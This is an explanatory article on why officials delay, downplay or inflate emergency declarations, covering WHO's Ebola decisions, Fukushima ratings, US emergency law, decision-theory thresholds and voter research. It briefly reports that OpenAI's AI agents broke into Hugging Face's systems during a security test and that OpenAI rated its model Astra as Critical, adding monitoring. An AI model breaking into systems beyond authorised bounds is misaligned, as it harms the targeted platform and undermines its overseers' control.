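# Political incentives to delay, downplay or inflate emergency declarations

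## What an emergency declaration is and who makes it

An emergency declaration is a formal statement by an authorised body that an event is an emergency. Presidents and governors declare emergencies after hurricanes and floods, health ministries declare outbreaks, and the World Health Organization (WHO) declares an emergency when a disease threatens to spread between countries. The declaration usually has practical effects, such as giving officials powers they normally lack, opening a relief fund, or obliging somebody to act.

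The person or body that decides whether to declare an emergency, called the declarer here, usually has a stake in the result. A government that announces an epidemic may lose a season's tourism income, while a governor who declares a disaster may bring in federal money. Declarers can therefore have reasons to delay, to describe an event as milder than it is, or to raise an alarm that the evidence does not support. This problem is old in public health and nuclear safety but newer in artificial intelligence, where companies grade the danger of their own models and have promised stronger safeguards, or a halt, when the grade is high enough.

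### Detecting, rating and declaring

News reports tend to conflate three steps: detecting an event (finding out that it is happening), rating it (giving it a severity rating on a published scale) and declaring it (formally stating that it is an emergency). Different people often take these steps at different times, and outsiders can mistake a failure at one step for a failure at another.

In 2026, eastern Congo had an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a rare type of Ebola. Muhumuza (2026), in *Uganda closes its border with Congo*, reported for the Associated Press that laboratories confirmed the virus weeks late because they were testing for a more common type. Congo then declared an outbreak on 15 May, and WHO declared an international emergency on 17 May. Counted from the first infections, the delay was weeks long, but for much of that time nobody knew what the disease was.

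Rating an event's severity can also be separate from declaring an emergency. Nuclear regulators grade accidents from 0 to 7 on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), with each step up about ten times as severe. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's page on INES, states apply the scale voluntarily to tell the public how serious an event is, and should not use it to trigger an emergency response. So a government could evacuate a town while its regulator still rated the accident a 4, without misusing the scale. The low rating would mislead people who take it as a guide to the danger, but it would not by itself delay the evacuation.

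In other systems the rating is binding. An AI company's safety policy, for example, may define a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards or a halt. Deciding that a model has reached that level is very nearly the same as declaring an emergency, so anyone who dislikes the consequences has a reason to object to the rating.

### What a declaration unlocks, and what it sets off

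On 13 March 2020 President Trump declared two emergencies over COVID-19, under two different laws. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Declarations of Emergency for COVID-19* compares them. The declaration under the Stafford Act, a disaster-relief law, made federal relief money available for all the states. The declaration under the National Emergencies Act brought no dedicated money, but it gave the president access to standby powers, which are powers in other statutes that a president can invoke only after declaring an emergency. The Congressional Research Service (2022) put their number at more than 100. The National Emergencies Act doesn't define an emergency. Under that law, an event becomes an emergency when the president proclaims it, so a critic who thinks the president has exaggerated has no statutory test to cite.

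WHO's Director-General can declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) under a treaty, the International Health Regulations. The declaration works more through duties and information than through money. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) sets out the amendments to the treaty that WHO's member states adopted in 2024. After declaring a PHEIC, the Director-General must issue temporary recommendations to governments. These expire after three months unless he extends them. WHO must also work to remove barriers to medicines and vaccines. The declaration also lifts a restriction that, with some exceptions, stops WHO from circulating an affected state's reports more widely among other states.

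A declaration can also be followed by measures that the rules don't prescribe. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), which declared the PHEIC on 17 May, advised that no country should close its borders or restrict travel and trade. The next day the United States barred most visitors from Congo, Uganda and South Sudan for 30 days, according to Scientific American's *U.S. bans travel from three African countries as Ebola outbreak spreads* (2026). Uganda shut its border with Congo on 27 May, as Muhumuza reported. The timing does not prove that the declaration caused either step, since both governments were also reacting to the disease itself, and Uganda had seven cases by then. Still, a health minister deciding whether to report the next outbreak will expect similar restrictions.

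A company is more likely to fear legal and financial consequences. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. A coalition of state attorneys general, including Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird, demanded answers from OpenAI, and on 24 August the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena. These officials objected to the hack, not to any admission of it. But a company may find it hard to distinguish the consequences of an incident from the consequences of admitting it, because the letters, subpoenas and investor worries all come after the public finds out.

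### Three kinds of declarer

The Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) alone decides whether to declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), but the International Health Regulations require him to rely in particular on information from the state where the event is happening. That state must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event as a possible PHEIC. The 24 hours run from the state's own assessment rather than from the first patient, so a government that is slow to assess an event can be slow to notify WHO without missing the deadline. The Director-General must also consult the state before declaring an emergency. If they cannot agree within 48 hours, he must follow a procedure that involves a committee of outside experts.

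In May 2026 the Director-General declared an emergency on limited evidence. WHO had eight laboratory-confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths in Congo, plus two confirmed cases in Uganda's capital with no apparent link to each other. It acknowledged significant uncertainty about how many people were infected. But eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which suggested that the outbreak was much larger than the count. On the day of the declaration, WHO had to withdraw a reported case in Kinshasa after a second test came back negative. Ten days later there were close to 1,000 suspected cases in eastern Congo, though some of that rise may reflect a more intensive search for cases.

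A national regulator can also declare an emergency, or at least rate its severity. Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency provisionally rated the Fukushima accident at INES level 5 on 18 March 2011 and at level 7, the top of the scale, on 12 April (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, *INES (the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale) Rating on the Events*, 2011).

Companies that rate their own products are the newest kind of declarer. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tests its models for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI research. A model rated High needs safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. If OpenAI has not yet worked out what safeguards would be adequate for a Critical model, the policy calls for halting further development. An internal advisory group makes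 recommendations, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for its model Astra. Twenty-seven days later, it confirmed the rating in its *Safety overview* (2026) and released the model on the same day.

### Whose interests are at stake

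Three parties besides the declarer matter in nearly every case: those who hold the evidence, those who bear the burden of a declaration, and those who are harmed if none is made in time.

| | Ebola, 2026 | Fukushima, 2011 | An OpenAI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarer | WHO's Director-General | Japan's nuclear regulator | OpenAI's leadership |
| Holds the evidence | The governments of Congo and Uganda | The plant's operator and the regulator | OpenAI |
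| Pays for a declaration | Travellers, traders, the affected countries | The operator and the nuclear industry | OpenAI, its investors and customers |
| Harmed if none comes | Patients, their contacts, neighbouring countries | People who judge their own risk by the rating | Anyone whom an attack using the model could reach |

Where different parties fill these roles, information can get stuck between them. WHO cannot declare an emergency it has not heard about from the government concerned or another source, and that government has a reason not to report because it expects travel bans. Where one party fills several roles, information is less likely to get stuck, but fewer people are in a position to contradict the decision. OpenAI makes the declaration, holds the evidence and bears the consequences. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes some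 of the combined effects on the company of the Hugging Face break-in and the provisional Astra rating: a two-week pause in one kind of training, a hold on its largest planned training run, and new monitoring that uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

The people who would suffer if no emergency were declared are often the weakest of the four parties, and they may not know that a decision is pending. Quite often, a declaration would also hurt them. A trader in eastern Congo loses income if the border closes and may lose a relative if the response comes late. The public therefore has interests on both sides of the decision, and the conflict is not simply between the public and a self-interested official.

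### Delay, downplaying, inflation and honest error

Delaying means declaring an emergency later than the evidence warranted. Downplaying means rating or describing an event as less serious than the evidence warranted. Inflating means declaring an emergency when the evidence did not warrant one, or rating an event as more serious than the evidence warranted. All three are judged by the evidence available at the time, regardless of how the event turned out.

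A false alarm, meaning a warning that is not followed by the predicted event, is therefore not the same as inflation. Suppose forecasters give a dam a 30% chance of failing overnight and the mayor evacuates the valley. The dam will hold in seven out of ten such cases, but evacuating may still be the right decision every time, depending on how the burden of moving people compares with the danger of leaving them there. A missed alarm, meaning a real emergency that nobody declared in time, is not always delay either. The Congolese laboratories that tested for the wrong type of Ebola missed weeks of transmission, but nothing in Muhumuza's account suggests that anyone withheld a positive result.

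A late declaration is evidence of a bad incentive only if the declarer already had, or could easily have obtained, the information that justified declaring, and also had a reason to delay. Even then, the incentive may not explain the delay, because almost every declarer has some reason to wait, and officials who have one can also be slow because of ordinary confusion. Attributing the delay to the incentive also requires evidence that it influenced the decision.

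Investigators look for that link in three places. The most direct is internal messages, such as the emails WHO officials exchanged in 2014 in the months before they declared Ebola in West Africa an international emergency. A message can show what an official knew on a given date and occasionally what the official feared. But people rarely write down motives that would discredit them, and leaked messages are not a representative sample of all those sent.

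Comparing officials' judgements with those of outside experts doesn't require a leak. If independent experts with the same data, or less, reached the graver conclusion weeks earlier, officials can't easily plead ignorance. But outsiders face few consequences for being wrong, and in any crisis some of them predict the worst. After a real disaster people remember those predictions, so the comparison is fair only if it includes everyone who offered a judgement at the time.

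Researchers can look for political influence in statistical patterns across many declarations without knowing what any official was thinking. If presidents approve disaster requests more readily from states that matter in the next election, after accounting for damage, politics is a likely explanation. But a researcher who measures damage badly may mistake need for favouritism, and a pattern across hundreds of decisions cannot establish why an official made any particular one.

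### The danger of hindsight

Investigators see all this evidence after the event, so hindsight bias distorts their judgement. People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how likely it was and how easily others could have foreseen it.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested the effect of hindsight on judgments about a decision much like an emergency declaration. They played 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording, with slides, about a new drawbridge. For $100,000 a year, the city could hire an operator for the winter to raise the bridge if ice and debris threatened to dam the river. A flood would cost $1 million, so everyone was given the rule that the operator was worth hiring if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%. One group heard the testimony as a planning committee, before the first winter. The others heard practically the same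 testimony as jurors, after the city had declined to hire an operator and the river had flooded. The jurors were told to judge the city by what it knew at the time.

Six of the 25 committee members (24%) voted to hire, while 29 of the 51 jurors (57%) held that the city should have done so. The judge also warned roughly half the jurors about hindsight and asked them to imagine other outcomes, but this made no measurable difference. Of those jurors, 56% found against the city, compared with 58% of the rest.

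The sample was small, the students decided alone rather than as a jury, and nobody told them that the plaintiff had the burden of proof. We also can't tell from the gap which group was closer to the truth. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that people looking ahead may underestimate what has not yet happened. The wider evidence is also mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a register of repeated studies, lists three attempts to replicate Baruch Fischhoff's 1975 experiment, which began this research. One, with 890 participants, found a clear effect, but the other two failed. Expertise does not seem to protect against hindsight bias. In the experiment summarised in Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*, professional judges who knew that harm had followed rated it as more foreseeable and found negligence more often.

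Hindsight also works against officials who do act. Kamin and Rachlinski describe an earlier study in which people judging the legality of a police search sided more with the person searched when the police had found nothing, even though legality does not depend on what the police find. An official who evacuates a town before a storm that turns away can expect similar treatment, so it is as easy to accuse officials unfairly of inflating an emergency as of delaying a declaration. Correcting for hindsight is laborious because an inquiry has to fix a date, list what information the official had then, and look at the warnings that came to nothing along with the one that came true. A memo predicting the disaster is much less damning if it was one of forty such memos that year than if it was the only one.

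## How an official weighs whether to declare

After an inquiry establishes what an official knew on a given day, it must still decide whether that knowledge justified declaring an emergency. It can use decision theory to set a threshold, based on the losses from an unnecessary declaration and the benefit of a necessary one.

### The threshold probability

Let p be the probability that the emergency is real, judged on the evidence available at the time. Let C be the cost of declaring when it is not real, such as lost trade and closed schools. Let L be the loss that declaring avoids when it is real, after subtracting the cost of the response. Declaring is better when

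pL > (1 − p)C, which is the same as p > C/(C + L).

The fraction C/(C + L) is the threshold probability. If C is 1 and L is 9, the threshold is 1/10, or 10%. Only the ratio matters, so C and L can be in dollars, lives or days of schooling, as long as both use the same unit. The 10% rule in Kamin and Rachlinski's drawbridge experiment came from the same ratio, because preventing the flood would have saved nine times the operator's pay, net of that pay.

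With a threshold this low, most declarations can be false alarms even when every decision is right. Of the declarations made at a probability of 12%, about 88% will be false alarms.

Doctors use the same formula to decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *The threshold model revisited* sets out Pauker and Kassirer's version, which starts from four outcomes: treated or untreated, sick or healthy. C is the net harm of treating a healthy patient, and L is the net benefit of treating a sick one. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, tested the idea on 41 participants, nearly all practising physicians, using written cases of a lung clot and of leukaemia. Fewer of them chose to treat when the harms of treatment rose relative to its benefits, as the formula implies. But a model that combined calculation with intuition and anticipated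 regret matched their choices better than calculation alone, even though the instructions had explained the rule.

C can also include effects on later emergencies. If false alarms make people ignore the next warning, the best threshold is higher than it would be for a single event, as Roulston and Smith (2004) found for weather forecasts.

### How private stakes move the threshold

C and L fall mostly on the public, but officials also have their own stakes, and an official who considers only those will put different numbers into the formula. Suppose the public would blame an official for all of C but give credit for only a fifth of L, or 1.8. The official's threshold is then 1/(1 + 1.8), or about 36%. When the probability is between 10% and 36%, declaring is better for the public but worse for the official. At 30%, for example, declaring has an expected gain of 2.7 for the public and an expected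 cost of 0.7, so an official who doesn't declare deprives the public of 2 units on average.

The imbalance between blame and credit causes the distortion. An official who bore a fifth of both C and L would have a threshold of 0.2/(0.2 + 1.8), which is again 10%.

Suppose that declaring also brings the official a reward, R, such as relief money for the district or a week of favourable television coverage, whether or not the emergency is real. The threshold becomes (C − R)/(C + 1.8). If R is 0.8, the threshold is 0.2/2.8, or about 7%, which is below the public's 10%. The reward leads an official who would have declared too late to declare too readily, even though the blame and credit are unchanged.

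The result is sensitive to the size of the reward. A reward of 0.4 leaves the threshold at 21%, which is still too high, and a reward of 0.72 brings it to exactly 10%. If the reward exceeds C, the official gains by declaring even when there is no chance of an emergency. The existence of a reward doesn't prove that an official inflated the threat, because the reward may only have offset part of the official's reluctance to declare.

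Economou, Stephenson and colleagues (2016), in *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings*, examined a similar conflict in British rainfall warnings, which run from green to red. They assigned separate losses to a typical member of the public and to a forecaster worried about embarrassment. Both lost 100 if heavy rain followed a green warning. If very little rain followed a red warning, the member of the public lost 25 and the forecaster lost 70. They then used forecasts and rainfall records for Devon to calculate the best warnings for each. A red warning was best for the public in the three heaviest of eight forecast categories, but it was never best for the forecaster.

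The automated tool then used by the Met Office, Britain's weather service, would have issued only one red warning in the winter of 2013–14, and its warnings resembled those that suited the forecaster. The resemblance isn't evidence that the Met Office was protecting its reputation, because Economou and colleagues made up the losses for illustration and the tool's rule wasn't based on explicit losses. They objected that, without stated losses, nobody could tell whose interests the rule served.

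### The value and cost of waiting

Officials deciding whether to declare an emergency can usually wait for another laboratory result or a new forecast. Waiting may prevent a false alarm, but if the emergency is real, the harm can grow in the meantime. A harm that doubles every week is four times as large after two weeks. The count of suspected Ebola cases in eastern Congo roughly quadrupled in the ten days after WHO's declaration, although the disease's spread did not necessarily account for all of the increase.

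Suppose an outbreak will do 1 unit of damage if the response starts today, 2 units if it starts after one doubling, 4 after two and 8 after three. If nobody ever responds, the damage levels off at 10. As in the earlier example, declaring today avoids 9 units of damage if the outbreak is real, and a needless declaration does 1 unit of damage. Suppose also that a conclusive test will be ready after two doublings. Waiting for it adds 3 units of damage if the outbreak is real and avoids 1 unit if it isn't. If p is the probability that the outbreak is real, waiting is better when 3p is less than 1 − p, which means when p is below 25%.

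In general, if D is the extra harm from waiting, declaring at once is better when p is above C/(C + D). The table gives this cut-off for tests of different speeds, first for the public and then for an official who bears all of C but only a fifth of D.

| When the conclusive test arrives | Extra harm from waiting (D) | Public's cut-off for declaring now | Official's cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one doubling | 1 | 50% | 83% |
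| After two doublings | 3 | 25% | 63% |
| After three doublings | 7 | 12.5% | 42% |
| Never | 9 | 10% | 36% |

Waiting for a quick test can be reasonable even when the probability of an emergency is 50%. If the test is three doublings away, the cut-off is close to the one for never testing. The official's cut-off is higher in every row. At a probability of 40%, with the test two doublings away, the official would rather wait than risk an embarrassing false alarm, and the harm from waiting falls on the people infected in the meantime.

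Real tests are seldom conclusive, which makes waiting for them less valuable. Waiting is pointless if no possible result would change the decision. Suppose the probability is 60% and the most reassuring result could only lower it to 30%. If the threshold for declaring is 10%, the official should declare whatever the result, and waiting only adds harm. An investigator can therefore learn a lot by asking what the official was waiting for, when it was due, and which result would have changed the decision. An official with good answers may have been right to wait, even if the outbreak then grew rapidly.

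Not every harm grows by doubling. A drought may worsen so slowly that taking another month of measurements does little damage. Before a hurricane, waiting may do almost no harm until there is only just enough time left to evacuate the coast, but waiting any longer can be disastrous.

### Blame, and credit for a disaster that did not happen

The one-fifth share of credit was an assumption, but political scientists have reasons to expect such an imbalance. Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones. He attributed this to voters' negativity bias, meaning that they react more strongly to losses than to gains. The tactics he listed include keeping an issue off the agenda, finding a scapegoat, passing the decision to somebody else, and joining the popular side once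 it is clear which one that is.

The political scientist Christopher Hood later sorted tactics for avoiding blame into three groups: managing how events look, shifting responsibility to others, and choosing policies that leave little room for blame. A health minister could use all three in one outbreak by calling the first cases isolated, leaving the decision to an expert committee, and following a fixed protocol exactly.

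Appointed officials may face the same imbalance from the politicians they answer to. The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants* reports on research by Poul Nielsen and Don Moynihan, who gave elected officials performance data about public bodies. The politicians became more willing to hold managers responsible, but only when the results were poor.

Blame avoidance can also push officials to declare, because they get blamed for missed alarms too, and hindsight makes that blame harsher. An official who expected to suffer twice the public's loss after a missed alarm would have a threshold of 1/(1 + 18), or about 5%, and would declare too readily. Which way blame avoidance pushes officials depends on which mistake people can more easily trace to them. An official signs the order for a needless evacuation, and the bills arrive within days. The harm from a late declaration often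 comes months afterwards, when the official may have left the post and people can blame the virus, the weather or another agency. But if a warning is in a named person's inbox and the disaster follows the same week, that person's silence is easier to trace, so blame avoidance would push them to raise the alarm.

The evidence on voters is also more mixed than Weaver's argument suggests. *The Negativity Bias and The Effect of Policy Change* (Owen, 2008) notes that studies of whole economies have found that voters punish bad times more than they reward good ones, while survey studies have tended to find no such asymmetry. Dodging blame may not work either. *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?* (Miller and Reeves, 2022) found in survey experiments that elected executives who accepted blame in a crisis kept more support than those who deflected it. Still, officials who believe that blame will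 end their careers will try to avoid it, even if they are wrong.

Officials may get no credit for a declaration that works, because preventing the harm can make the declaration look exactly like a false alarm. An outbreak that health workers contain at 20 cases resembles one that would have died out at 20 cases anyway. In the worst case, the public imposes the same political penalty, C, whether the emergency was imaginary or the response succeeded. An official who expected that, and who cared about nothing else, would never declare.

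### Do voters reward prevention?

The best-known evidence on credit comes from American presidential elections. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, combined voting records, disaster damage and federal spending for 3,141 counties and equivalent areas over the five elections from 1988 to 2004. They excluded Alaska, which doesn't report votes by county. For each county, they measured spending per person in the three years before each election, separating disaster relief from preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning. They then compared each county with itself over time, allowing for national swings, disaster damage and the incumbent party's previous vote there.

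Relief spending won votes for the president's party. An increase from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one additional vote for every $27,000 of relief. The estimated effect of preparedness spending on votes was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Yet preparedness was a much better investment than relief. Healy and Malhotra estimated that each $1 spent on it prevented more than $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in the long run. These are averages, and the next project funded would probably save less. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

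The reasons voters behaved this way are less clear. They rewarded relief paid directly to individuals but not shared relief such as debris removal. They may prefer cheques to public works, but only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, too little to test the idea. Spending just before an election had about the same effect as spending over three years, so voters weren't simply forgetting. Larger preparedness projects did no better with voters than small ones. Healy and Malhotra had no measure of news coverage, so they could not check whether voters had heard of the projects.

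Presidents also gave more relief to counties that had voted more heavily for their party, about 1.8% more for each extra percentage point of the vote at the previous election. The comparison allows for that previous vote, but other political calculations could still explain part of the result. Relief does not always win voters' support. The government sent more than $94.8 billion to the Gulf Coast after Hurricane Katrina, but the president's party lost heavily in the next two elections.

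Morvan and Paty (2024), in *Natural disasters and voter gratitude*, found a similar pattern among French mayors who sought re-election between 2008 and 2020. A disaster reduced a mayor's chances of winning. Prevention plans reduced the harm to the town's budget, but voters did not reward mayors for them.

The main challenge comes from Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% said the government should put prevention spending first, and 20% said relief. Respondents also rated an imaginary governor seeking re-election who had either raised spending, paying for it with higher taxes and cuts elsewhere, or declined to. Raising prevention spending helped the governor 3.3 times as much as raising relief spending. A second survey in 2023, after the pandemic had faded from the news, again found a strong preference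 for prevention.

People may not vote the way they answer questions about an imaginary governor, and the sample was not random, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. Since 1990, state legislatures had put 11 referendums on disaster preparedness on general-election ballots. Voters approved nine of them (82%), compared with 75% of legislature-referred referendums in general. This offers some reassurance, but 11 is a small number, and sponsors may have timed some of the referendums to follow a disaster.

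The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Survey respondents were told exactly what the governor had done, whereas real voters may never hear about a reinforced levee. Gilens and colleagues suggest this is a likely reason prevention goes unrewarded. Healy and Malhotra report weak evidence that voters reward prevention they can see. Project Impact, a federal programme, gave grants to selected communities and worked openly with local leaders and businesses. Between 1996 and 2000 the president's party did 1.9 percentage points better in those counties than elsewhere, although other differences between the counties could explain the gap.

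Voters may also doubt that prevention will work. Hartmann (2023), in *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, asked people in flood-prone southern Malawi to choose between imaginary candidates. They preferred candidates who had put effort into relief over those who had put effort into preparedness. But when they were told that the preparedness had been effective, they valued it about as much as effective relief. In Mexico City, a programme helped households cope with water shortages, and they could see the benefit for themselves. Calacino and Martinez-Alvarez (2025), in *Voters Can Reward Climate Adaptation Policy*, found more support for the governing party in the neighbourhoods that received the programme.

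An early declaration is harder for voters to credit than a levee or a water tank, because they cannot see the epidemic it prevented. Politicians may also expect less credit than they would get. Gilens and colleagues report that Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, found the public equally interested in preparedness and relief, while state legislators believed their constituents cared more about relief. How readily an official declares depends on the credit the official expects, so a mistaken belief of this kind can delay a declaration as much as an ungrateful public can.

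### What the formula leaves out

The formula describes one person making a yes-or-no choice, but many declarations come from groups, where the voting rule can matter as much as anyone's incentives. Suppose three committee members have thresholds of 10%, 20% and 36%. The committee acts at 10% if any one member can declare, at 20% if it needs a majority, and at 36% if it needs unanimity. Sharing a decision also spreads the blame, which might make each member bolder or leave nobody feeling responsible for deciding.

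Officials with no private stake can also disagree about whether to declare. Suppose two of them both put the probability at 15%. One thinks a declaration would avoid a loss of 9 for every 1 it risks, which gives a threshold of 10%, and wants to declare. The other doubts that the public would comply, puts the avoidable loss at 4, and so has a threshold of 20%. An outsider who knew only that the second official had held back might wrongly suspect a private motive. Officials can also differ in their estimates of p, particularly early on, when the evidence amounts to a few samples and a rumour.

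Some officials declare out of professional duty, because the criteria in the rules have been met or because they think a doctor or an engineer owes it to the public, and they accept the damage to their careers. The formula is more useful if it leaves out duty and predicts what a self-interested official would do, given the blame and rewards that outsiders can observe. Officials who did otherwise are then evidence that something else influenced them. If researchers instead counted duty as a private penalty for staying silent, they could make the formula fit any decision by adjusting the size of the penalty, and it would no longer explain why officials decide as they do.

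## Travel bans, diplomacy and the timing of health emergencies

Countries with the disease might lose tourists or close mines if WHO's Director-General declares an international health emergency, or PHEIC. WHO depends on their governments for case counts and permission to work there, so a declaration that angers them can hurt WHO too. These countries' interests can therefore delay a declaration even when the Director-General personally has little to gain by waiting.

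### How WHO decides

The International Health Regulations define a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) as an extraordinary event that puts other states at risk through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. Before 2005 the regulations covered only a short list of diseases, such as cholera, plague and yellow fever. The definition can now cover any disease, including an unknown one, but somebody has to judge what counts as extraordinary.

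Before declaring an emergency, the Director-General normally convenes an Emergency Committee of outside experts. The affected states present their views, and the committee advises whether the event meets the definition and what WHO should recommend to governments. The Director-General may reject the advice.

The definition of a health emergency covers the event but not the consequences of declaring it an emergency. A declaration that brings little help and heavy travel restrictions could do more harm than good, even when the event clearly fits the definition. Much of the argument over WHO's decisions since 2014 has been about whether officials may take those consequences into account.

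Governments feared such restrictions long before the PHEIC existed. In 1851 twelve European states held the first International Sanitary Conference, hoping to agree on quarantine rules that would protect people without badly damaging trade. Worsnop (2017) recounts in *Provoking Barriers* that 33 countries imposed stricter measures than the rules allowed after a 1965 cholera outbreak in Iran, Afghanistan, Uzbekistan and Iraq. India faced similar measures over plague in the 1990s, as did Peru over cholera.

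### West Africa, 2014

Ebola began spreading in Guinea in December 2013, and WHO announced the outbreak on 23 March 2014. Margaret Chan, then Director-General, declared a PHEIC on 8 August, when there were 1,779 confirmed and suspected cases and nearly 1,000 deaths. The Associated Press later obtained internal emails and memos from the months in between, and CBS News published its account as *Political considerations delayed WHO Ebola response, emails show*.

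WHO's staff were worried early. In a memo on 25 March, they told the agency's Africa director that health workers were dying, that Guinea had never had Ebola before, and that Liberia and Sierra Leone had already reported infections. In mid-April Jean-Bosco Ndihokubwayo, an Ebola specialist in the Africa office, wrote to Geneva that the known cases were the tip of an iceberg, and asked for half a dozen experienced responders. Pierre Formenty, another specialist, went to Guinea's capital and learned of patients with no known link to other cases, so part of the epidemic was going undetected.

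In public, WHO was calmer. Its spokesman Gregory Hartl told reporters in early April that the outbreak was no different from earlier ones. On Twitter he asked whether people wanted to disrupt the economy of a whole region over 130 suspected and confirmed cases.

By early June this was the largest Ebola outbreak on record. On 4 June the WHO scientist Lucien Manga told Sylvie Briand, who headed the pandemic and epidemic diseases department in Geneva, that senior staff in Africa had proposed declaring an international emergency. Briand replied the next day that a declaration wouldn't help control the epidemic and might harm the countries involved. She preferred diplomacy and regarded a declaration as a last resort.

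On 10 June Briand, her superior Keiji Fukuda and others sent Chan a memo warning that cases might soon appear in Mali, Ivory Coast and Guinea-Bissau. They also advised that declaring an emergency, or even convening a committee to discuss one, "could be seen as a hostile act". Chan declared an emergency 59 days later.

Guinea's government gave WHO only confirmed cases and deaths, leaving out suspected and probable ones. Formenty wrote in a trip report that officials wanted to reassure foreigners working in the mines, which bring in most of the country's foreign currency. The hajj, the pilgrimage to Mecca, was another worry because it fell in October, and new Saudi travel restrictions would have been a political problem for the government of a mostly Muslim country. When WHO published figures that conflicted with the ministry's, the authorities saw this as a threat to their credibility. A government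 spokesman later denied that officials had ever tried to hide the scale of the outbreak.

### Politics or misjudgement

WHO spokeswoman Margaret Harris denied that politics had delayed the declaration, CTV News reported. She said political considerations "did not play a role" and that people had misinterpreted the leaked documents. According to WHO, people moved so freely between Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone that the agency wanted to see whether countries outside this zone were at risk. Harris said such a risk emerged only in July, when a sick passenger flew from Liberia to Nigeria.

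That explanation is hard to reconcile with the 10 June memo, in which WHO's own officials named three more countries that the virus might soon reach. The definition of a PHEIC requires a risk of international spread, which exists before any infected person travels abroad. Christopher Stokes of Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity treating many of the patients, found it strange to deny that an epidemic in three countries was international. Tom Frieden, then director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), activated the agency's emergency operations centre on 9 July, a month before WHO's declaration. His decision was easier than Chan's, though, because it was unlikely to set off travel bans.

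A panel that WHO commissioned to assess its response found "significant and unjustifiable delays" in the declaration. In *The Law of Responsibility and the World Health Organisation*, Eccleston-Turner and McArdle cite this finding and argue that the delay was also unlawful. They reason that WHO's constitution obliges it to coordinate international health work and fight epidemics, which it can't do without declaring emergencies promptly. A 2012 agreement with the African Union, they say, strengthened this duty. However, WHO's constitution doesn't mention PHEICs, and they acknowledge substantial problems in holding an international organisation responsible in this way.

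Harris's flat denial is untenable because the leaked messages show senior officials weighing diplomatic and economic harm as they advised against a declaration. The messages don't establish what Chan would have done without that advice, or that the officials were merely protecting themselves. Briand's main concern was the affected countries, and she later told the Associated Press that for a developing country a declaration was "sort of a death warrant". Lost wages harm the public, so they belong in C, the cost of declaring. Even a government's anger can harm the public if the government responds by withholding data or keeping foreign doctors out.

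Misjudgement and shortages also contributed. Earlier Ebola outbreaks had usually ended after a few hundred cases at most, and some leading specialists expected this one to do the same. WHO's outbreak department had shrunk by about 20% in 2013, and by mid-2014 it was also handling polio and a new respiratory disease, MERS.

It's also uncertain how much an earlier declaration would have helped. After the declaration, the United States committed up to 3,000 troops, and Britain, France, China and Cuba sent or promised help. But the American commitment came on 16 September, more than five weeks later, when the epidemic had already grown a great deal. The United Nations created a special Ebola mission about a month after the declaration, according to CIDRAP, a news service on infectious diseases. The rising death toll may have prompted the aid as much as Chan did. Bruce Aylward, WHO's top Ebola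 official, said one might expect a declaration to make the world send people and money, but governments had decided to restrict travel instead.

### Did the declaration cause the bans?

Worsnop's study provides a way to check Aylward's complaint. She searched newspapers and government documents for restrictions that WHO's 194 member states imposed over Ebola between 23 March 2014 and 21 January 2015. WHO had recommended no general ban on travel or trade, so she counted visa restrictions, flight cancellations and demands for Ebola-free certificates as excessive. She found that 44 states had imposed at least one of these measures.

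Only two of the 44 states acted before the declaration on 8 August. Gambia ordered airlines to cancel flights from the affected countries in April, then relented in May, and Bahrain acted on 4 August. The other 42 acted from 9 August onward. Almost half of all the states that imposed restrictions did so within about two weeks of the declaration.

The declaration and the bans could still both have been reactions to a worsening outbreak. To test this, Worsnop modelled the number of states that introduced restrictions each day. With the number of cases held constant, about 1.29 more states a day introduced them in the two weeks after the declaration than at other times, or about 18 extra states in total. Cases and deaths did not predict restrictions. Media coverage did, but the increase in those two weeks remained after she controlled for it. This was a demanding test because the declaration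 probably caused some of the coverage.

She also considered whether powerful governments had become alarmed in early August, pressed WHO to act and then closed their own borders. If so, richer countries should have been more likely to impose restrictions in the fortnight, but they were not, whereas African countries were.

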